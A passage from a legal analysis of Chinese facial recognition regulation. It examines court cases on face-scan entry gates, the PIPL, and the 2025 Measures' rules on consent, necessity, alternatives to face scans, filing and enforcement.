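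The court did not apply Article 4, so it never considered whether Gu had agreed freely when he moved in, given that the only gate required a scan. It also did not cite the PIPL, which had been in force for more than six months. Articles 15, 16 and 47 of that law fitted his situation well and would apply equally to a wildlife park. Because the court did not use them, the judgment is a weak precedent for customers, though it is a strong one for residents.

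The 2021 Provisions do not apply to processing that took place before 1 August 2021, so they did not cover Guo's dispute. The People's Daily commentary defended this cut-off as a way to balance punishing infringements against encouraging technology. The Tianjin gate dated from 2020 but was still in use, and the judges applied Article 10 without discussing the cut-off. If other courts do the same, companies will not be able to keep face-only gates merely because they installed them before August 2021.

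### Suing at one's own cost

Gu recovered what he had spent, but only after losing once and paying a lawyer without knowing whether he would get the money back. Even a winning claimant faces that risk, because under Article 8 a court may count reasonable lawyers' fees as part of the loss but does not have to. Article 9 allows a person to seek an injunction, which could bring quicker relief, though Dentons compares the conditions to a likelihood of success and irreparable harm. The order in Gu's case helped only him, so his neighbours would have to ask for an alternative themselves and sue if the branch refused.

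Scholars writing after the reforms still saw remedies as a weak point. Song Dingbonan and Zhang Jiahao (2024), in *新安全格局下人脸识别技术应用的法律规制* ("Governing Facial Recognition by Law in a New Security Environment"), list remedies as one of three problems, with the regulation of different settings and fragmented supervision, and call for easier access to the courts. Du had wondered in September 2021 whether many people would sue at all. He reports a count by Chu Xia, who wrote for the Supreme People's Court's case academy and found 422 cases by searching for "facial recognition". All were administrative penalties from before the PIPL, so the count cannot show whether many people would sue.

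A public interest lawsuit spares the individual the cost of suing. The 2021 Provisions allow such suits over facial information, and Article 70 of the PIPL lets prosecutors and consumer organisations sue when unlawful processing has infringed the rights of many people. Duan Liqiong and Tan Jingyi (2024), in *大规模个人信息侵权中非物质性损害的要件认定及救济导向* ("Establishing and Remedying Non-Material Damage in Large-Scale Personal Information Infringement"), discuss China's first civil suit of this kind over facial information. Duan and Tan, who work at the Guangzhou Internet Court, argue that a wrongdoer should pay for non-material harm if the harm is significant and objective and the wrongdoing caused the risk of a leak. They would reduce the payment if the wrongdoer repairs the damage in other ways, for instance by warning the public about the wrongdoing. Compensation for non-material harm would help where nobody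 has yet lost money, as is usual after an unwanted face scan.

Article 70 gives prosecutors a firmer legal basis than they had in 2019, when Guo first considered such a suit, and they have focused on housing compounds in particular. Huanqiu reported that in January 2026 the Supreme People's Procuratorate published six model cases on personal information, including one in which prosecutors in Chongqing had pressed property managers and developers to change how they used facial recognition.

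## Do the 2025 Measures set limits beyond consent?

Chinese law became much stricter about consent in 2021, but several scholars doubted that even carefully obtained consent could control facial recognition. Hu Ling (2021), who then taught law at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, treats the technology as an identity system in *刷脸* ("Face Scanning"). Hu argues that face scanning centralises the power to authenticate people, because the proof of identity is no longer in an object they carry. A guard can check a card by looking at it, but a face proves identity only when compared with a stored record. Hu also worries that the systems behind the scanner will automatically combine information about a person, which could lead to discrimination. A visitor who agrees to a scan at one gate can hardly judge that risk.

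Hong Yanqing sees a similar danger of monitoring that covers every setting and every part of a person's life. Hong's 2024 paper, *人脸识别技术应用的分层治理理论与制度进路* ("Layered Governance of Facial Recognition"), proposes separate controls at four layers: application, system, technology and information. At a park, for instance, the application layer might cover whether to scan visitors at all, and the information layer how long to keep their data. A visitor's consent has little effect on how the operator builds the system or what the system connects to.

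Zhao Jingwu's *人脸识别技术应用的利益权衡与合法性认定* ("Weighing Interests and Determining Legality in Facial Recognition", 2024), in the same issue of the journal *法律科学* ("Science of Law"), rejects both a complete ban and complete permission. Zhao thinks it is too crude to set the public interest against the individual's, and would weigh the interests of individuals, industry, users of the technology and the wider public together. On this view, a public-security purpose does not by itself make a face scan in a public place lawful. Weighing four interests is more realistic than weighing two, but it gives a judge more room to reach either result.

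Other scholars commented in *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), a People's Daily report on the new rules. Cheng Xiao of Tsinghua University discussed a home renovation company that secretly recorded customers' faces on camera and so knew which branches they had visited and how they had bargained. Cheng considered this a plain breach of the rule of notice and consent. In Wang Xixin of Peking University's view, people facing large organisations and complex processing cannot easily stay informed and make their own choices, so the state must protect them through administrative enforcement and public interest litigation. Enforcing the consent rule would deal with the company Cheng described but would do less for customers who receive a proper notice and still cannot judge what they are agreeing to.

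### Which duties consent can lift

The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 June. Under Article 6, where processing is based on consent, the person must give it separately, voluntarily, explicitly and with full knowledge, and the processor must provide a convenient way to withdraw it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

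Most of the other duties apply whether or not the person has agreed.

| Article | What the processor must do | Can the person's consent lift the duty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, and choose the method that affects people least | No |
| 8 | Keep facial information on the device and not send it out over the internet | Yes, if the consent is separate |
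| 8 | Keep the information no longer than the purpose requires | No |
| 9 | Assess the effects on people in advance and keep the report for at least three years | No |
| 10 | Offer another way to verify identity if one would serve the same purpose | No |
| 13 | Install equipment in public places only if public security requires it, and put up a clear sign | No |
| 15 | File with the provincial cyberspace authority within 30 working days of storing 100,000 people's facial information | No |

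On paper, this gives Lao and the later critics much of what they wanted. But Article 4 mostly repeats requirements from the PIPL, and it does not define "sufficient necessity" either. Baker McKenzie's *China: New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) treats necessity as sufficient where the technology has practical value, such as greater security or convenience. The Hangzhou judges approved the park's gates on much the same grounds. If regulators adopted this reading, Article 4 would rule out very little, because almost every face scanner offers some convenience.

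Article 9 requires the processor to assess whether its purpose and method are necessary, what harm a leak could do, and whether its safeguards match the risk. This should make those questions harder to skip. The processor must repeat the assessment if the purpose or method changes. However, it conducts the assessment itself and does not have to publish the result. A processor below the filing threshold does not have to show the report to any outsider unless an inspector asks for it.

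There is also some doubt about what counts as separate consent at a gate. Baker McKenzie cites a recommended national standard from 2022 that accepts active cooperation as consent, such as looking into the device, making a particular gesture or walking through a labelled lane. Merely entering an area with cameras may not be enough. Lao had criticised the Hangzhou courts for treating cooperation as consent, and the standard comes close to doing the same. The standard is compatible with Article 6 only if it describes how people may express consent and the processor must still inform them fully and leave them free to refuse.

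### What the regulators dropped from the 2023 draft

The CAC published a draft of the Measures in August 2023. Baker McKenzie, which compares the draft with the final version, explains that the regulators wanted to avoid excessive restrictions and to balance the protection of facial information against innovation.

The most important change from the draft is that businesses no longer have to give priority to other methods that serve equally well. The final Article 10 only forbids them from making facial recognition the sole method of verification. A park that could check identity cards just as well would have had to prefer them under the draft, but it may now install face gates if it keeps a card reader beside them. The draft was therefore closer to Lao's view that a business should not collect facial data for a task it can do without it. The final text relies more on the visitor's choice,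 and so on consent.

The regulators also raised the filing threshold from 10,000 people to 100,000. They removed a requirement that systems serving the public meet level three of China's graded cybersecurity scheme, a relatively high tier, although a voluntary national standard still recommends it.

### Training data and one-to-many searches

Article 2 exempts the processing of facial information for research and development or for training algorithms. In a note to its English translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, calls this a loophole that allows apparently unrestricted use. Baker McKenzie thinks the PIPL's general requirements probably still apply.

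The law firm has the better argument, since ministries cannot exempt anyone from a statute. A developer that trains a model on visitors' faces still needs a legal ground under the PIPL and sufficient necessity, and it cannot simply reuse data that visitors gave for entry. But it is exempt from the specific duties in the Measures, including on-device storage and filing. This exemption matters because training requires large collections of faces, which need the most oversight.

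The definitions leave another gap. Article 10 covers only identity verification, which Article 19 of the Chinese text defines as a one-to-one comparison. Article 12, which forbids coercing people into face scans on the pretext of handling business or improving service, is also limited to verification. Article 11 mentions both verification and the identification of a particular person, so the drafters evidently had the distinction in mind.

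A literal reading leads to an odd result. If a visitor first presents a card and the gate compares the visitor's face with the record for that card, the park must offer an alternative. If the visitor only looks at a camera and the software searches the records of all pass holders, Article 10 does not apply, although the search is more intrusive. Regulators are unlikely to accept this distinction. The People's Daily report gave a gym that forces members to scan their faces as an example of what Article 10 covers, without addressing how the software makes the comparison. A court could also apply Article 10 to both kinds of gate because both are meant to confirm that a visitor holds a pass. That reasoning would not help a shopper whom a hidden camera identifies, since nobody is asking the shopper to prove anything.

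Other state rules on verifying identity also take precedence over Article 10. *持身份证入住仍需刷脸？* (2026), a commentary by the business news outlet Yicai, questioned whether local rules had enough legal basis to require face scans from short-term rental guests who already carried identity cards. If any local rule counted as a state rule, local governments could remove the right to an alternative to facial recognition, one industry at a time.

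### Cameras in public places

Article 13 repeats the PIPL's rule that facial recognition equipment is allowed in public places only where public security requires it. It leaves out the PIPL's provision that an operator may use the data for other purposes with separate consent. The omission probably changes little, because the Measures cannot repeal a provision of a statute. Chinese lawyers disagree about the harder question of whether consent can justify a camera that never served public security.

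Li Huaisheng of China University of Political Science and Law took the strict view of a photo machine in a Shanghai park. The machine offered visitors free composite portraits of their "future baby", and prosecutors in Huangpu District found more than 10,000 photographs stored on it, including clear pictures of passers-by. Guan Xin and Ma Jingyu (2026), in *公园AI拍照设备违规保存上万张高清人脸*, report that the operator had neither informed visitors nor obtained separate consent. Its app also bundled the privacy policy with terms allowing permanent storage. Li told them that equipment collecting faces for entertainment plainly fails the public-security test. On this view, better consent forms would not make the collection lawful, and they could not cover the passers-by anyway.

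Li's conclusion fits the PIPL better than the Measures. The PIPL covers any equipment that captures images in public places, whereas the Measures cover only technology that identifies people, and a machine that makes baby pictures may not identify anyone. The prosecutors were also less strict than Li. After they intervened, the operator added notices and agreed to delete data, revise its privacy policy and let users close their accounts, but the reported terms did not require it to remove the machine.

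Huang Yinxu, a law professor at Renmin University, gave consent a larger role when discussing tourist sites that film visitors and sell them the clips. Visitors scan their faces to find their own clips, but by then the cameras have recorded everyone who passed. In CCTV News's *景区AI智能抓拍 如何保护个人隐私？* (2026), Huang said that a prominent sign cannot replace consent. In Huang's view, operators whose cameras extract facial information must explain the purpose and storage period beforehand and obtain specific authorisation through a separate tick box. This implies that the filming would be lawful if operators did both.

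Official practice is closer to Huang's position. On 15 September 2026 the CAC published the case of a real estate company in Chongqing that had installed more than ten cameras at its offices and collected over 5,000 customers' facial records. According to the CAC notice, as Xinhua republished it, the company used the records to identify customers and match them with agents for marketing. Li Hongjiang, Hu Yang and Wang Yilu, lawyers at the Guantao firm, explain that a developer would want this to avoid paying commission on buyers whose faces the software already has on record, since the agent did not bring them in as new customers.

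The local authority ordered the company to correct its conduct, warned it and fined it. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) calls this the first published enforcement case its author had seen that directly involves Article 26 of the PIPL. The link to Article 26 is an inference, since the notice cites neither that article nor the 2025 Measures. In the notice, the authority faulted the company for failing to inform customers properly and obtain their separate consent, but did not object that the cameras were unrelated to public security. The officials may not have regarded the offices as a public place. Even so, a developer reading the notice would conclude that it needs a better consent form.

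### A gate like the one in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou park's message of October 2019 would almost certainly break Article 10 if it were sent today, because the park had been admitting the same people by fingerprint. Article 12 would also count against the park, because it justified the change as a convenience for visitors. Guo would not need to show that the park had altered his contract. A new customer who had agreed to facial recognition from the start could still ask for another way to enter.

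CCTV News's *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采* (2026) reports a similar case. In July 2026, police in Gansu inspected an amusement park and found entry gates and lockers that worked only by facial recognition. They concluded that the park had not informed customers, had no specific purpose or sufficient necessity for collecting faces, and had not taken technical security measures. They penalised the park and supervised the destruction of the facial information it had kept. The police took a markedly stricter view of necessity than the Hangzhou judges. It is unclear how far that view extends, because the published summary does not explain whether the park could have kept its face gates by adding a card reader, and the lack of notice would have made any consent defective anyway.

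Another park, in the Shunde district of Foshan, had refused to activate annual passes without a face scan. After Southern Metropolis Daily reported this, the park announced on 10 August 2026 that visitors could choose between their face, their identity card and a physical pass checked against the card. Holders of passes they had not yet activated could get a refund, according to Xie Xiaoqing's report in that newspaper. Guo had asked for nearly the same thing in 2019. Here, a complaint and bad publicity brought about the change without a lawsuit.

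An alternative to face scans may be available only part of the time. Tang Jingyi (2026), in *无人值守不刷脸难入场？* ("No Entry Without a Face Scan When Unstaffed?"), found that a Guangzhou branch of the gym chain 24/7 Fitness admitted members who refused face scans only when staff were there to open the door, from 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. At other hours members had to scan their faces, although the gym's name advertises round-the-clock opening. Branches of three competing chains admitted members at any hour by QR code or changing password. Lawyers Tang interviewed concluded that the face scan was not sufficiently necessary. The comparison is better evidence on necessity than anything the Hangzhou courts or Lao had, because it shows that businesses of the same kind manage without face scans.

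It remains unclear whether Article 13 would forbid a face gate that visitors freely choose, and the same doubt already existed under the PIPL's similar rule. If Article 13 banned all such gates, Article 10 would be largely pointless in parks and gyms, where it is meant to give people an alternative to a face scan. A sensible reading would apply Article 13 mainly to cameras that scan people as they pass and Article 10 to devices that people deliberately use. The text does not make this distinction, so a cautious park would do better to use cards.

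### Filings and penalties

The Measures create no penalties of their own. Article 18 refers violations to existing laws, which may be why the CAC notice on the Chongqing company cites the PIPL and the Network Data Regulations instead. Article 17 lets anyone complain to the authorities, who must report back on the outcome. Complaining is cheaper than suing for someone in Guo's position, and it brings the law closer to Wang's view that the state should take on more of the responsibility.

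Filing began soon after the Measures took effect. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule*, citing the regulatory news service MLex, reports that 69 organisations in Beijing had started the process and were awaiting review. The figure shows that large processors took the duty seriously, but not how many others should have filed. The threshold would also have missed the Chongqing company, whose 5,000 records fell below even the draft's threshold of 10,000 people. Filing helps regulators find large databases, but many of the practices customers complain about happen in small ones.

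Enforcement against small operators depends more on complaints and local inspections. Tang reports that the cyberspace office in Chongqing's Bishan district summoned five gyms over faulty consent procedures and weak protection of members' data. MLex's *Illegal facial data collection results in fine for business* describes a fine on a Chongqing real estate firm during a municipal crackdown, which may be the case that the CAC later publicised. Because the authorities choose which cases to publish, these examples show what they regard as unlawful, not how often they act. In every case with published findings, the operator had also failed to inform people or obtain proper consent. The authorities have yet to publish a penalty against a business that met both requirements but failed the necessity requirement. Such a penalty would be the clearest sign that the limit in Article 4 applies independently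 of consent.

### The national identity service

Article 11 encourages processors to verify people through the national population database or the national online identity service, so that gyms, parks and other private operators would keep fewer face databases of their own. This would limit the damage from leaks, but it would also considerably increase the centralisation that Hu described.

In an interview with the magazine Nanfengchuang about the draft identity scheme, Hu pointed out that Chinese platforms had long identified users mainly by their phone numbers, which people must buy under their real names. Telecom operators therefore held users' real identities, and other services relied on that information indirectly. The national service, which began in July 2025, puts the state in a similar position. People register with the Ministry of Public Security using their identity card and a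 face scan, and can then log in to other services with the credential it issues.

Use of the national service is voluntary, but human rights groups fear that it will make online anonymity still harder. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China: New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online* (2026) describes further rules, due to take effect in March 2027, for a blockchain-based digital identity built on the same service. The rules encourage people to use this identity for taxes, transport and digital currency, and the group warns that this could let the authorities connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. A park visitor's separate consent would offer little protection against that, and the Measures treat the national service only as a way to make facial information safer.

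Huang (2025) is more hopeful about the same development. *端侧人工智能时代的人脸识别技术治理转型* ("Governing Facial Recognition in the Age of On-Device AI") argues that facial recognition is valuable because it can link a person's physical and digital identities, and that China should treat it as digital infrastructure as well as a security tool. Huang would regulate each use according to whether it is necessary and how well it fits its setting. Hu's concern about who controls authentication is especially relevant to infrastructure, which is much harder to avoid than a wildlife park.
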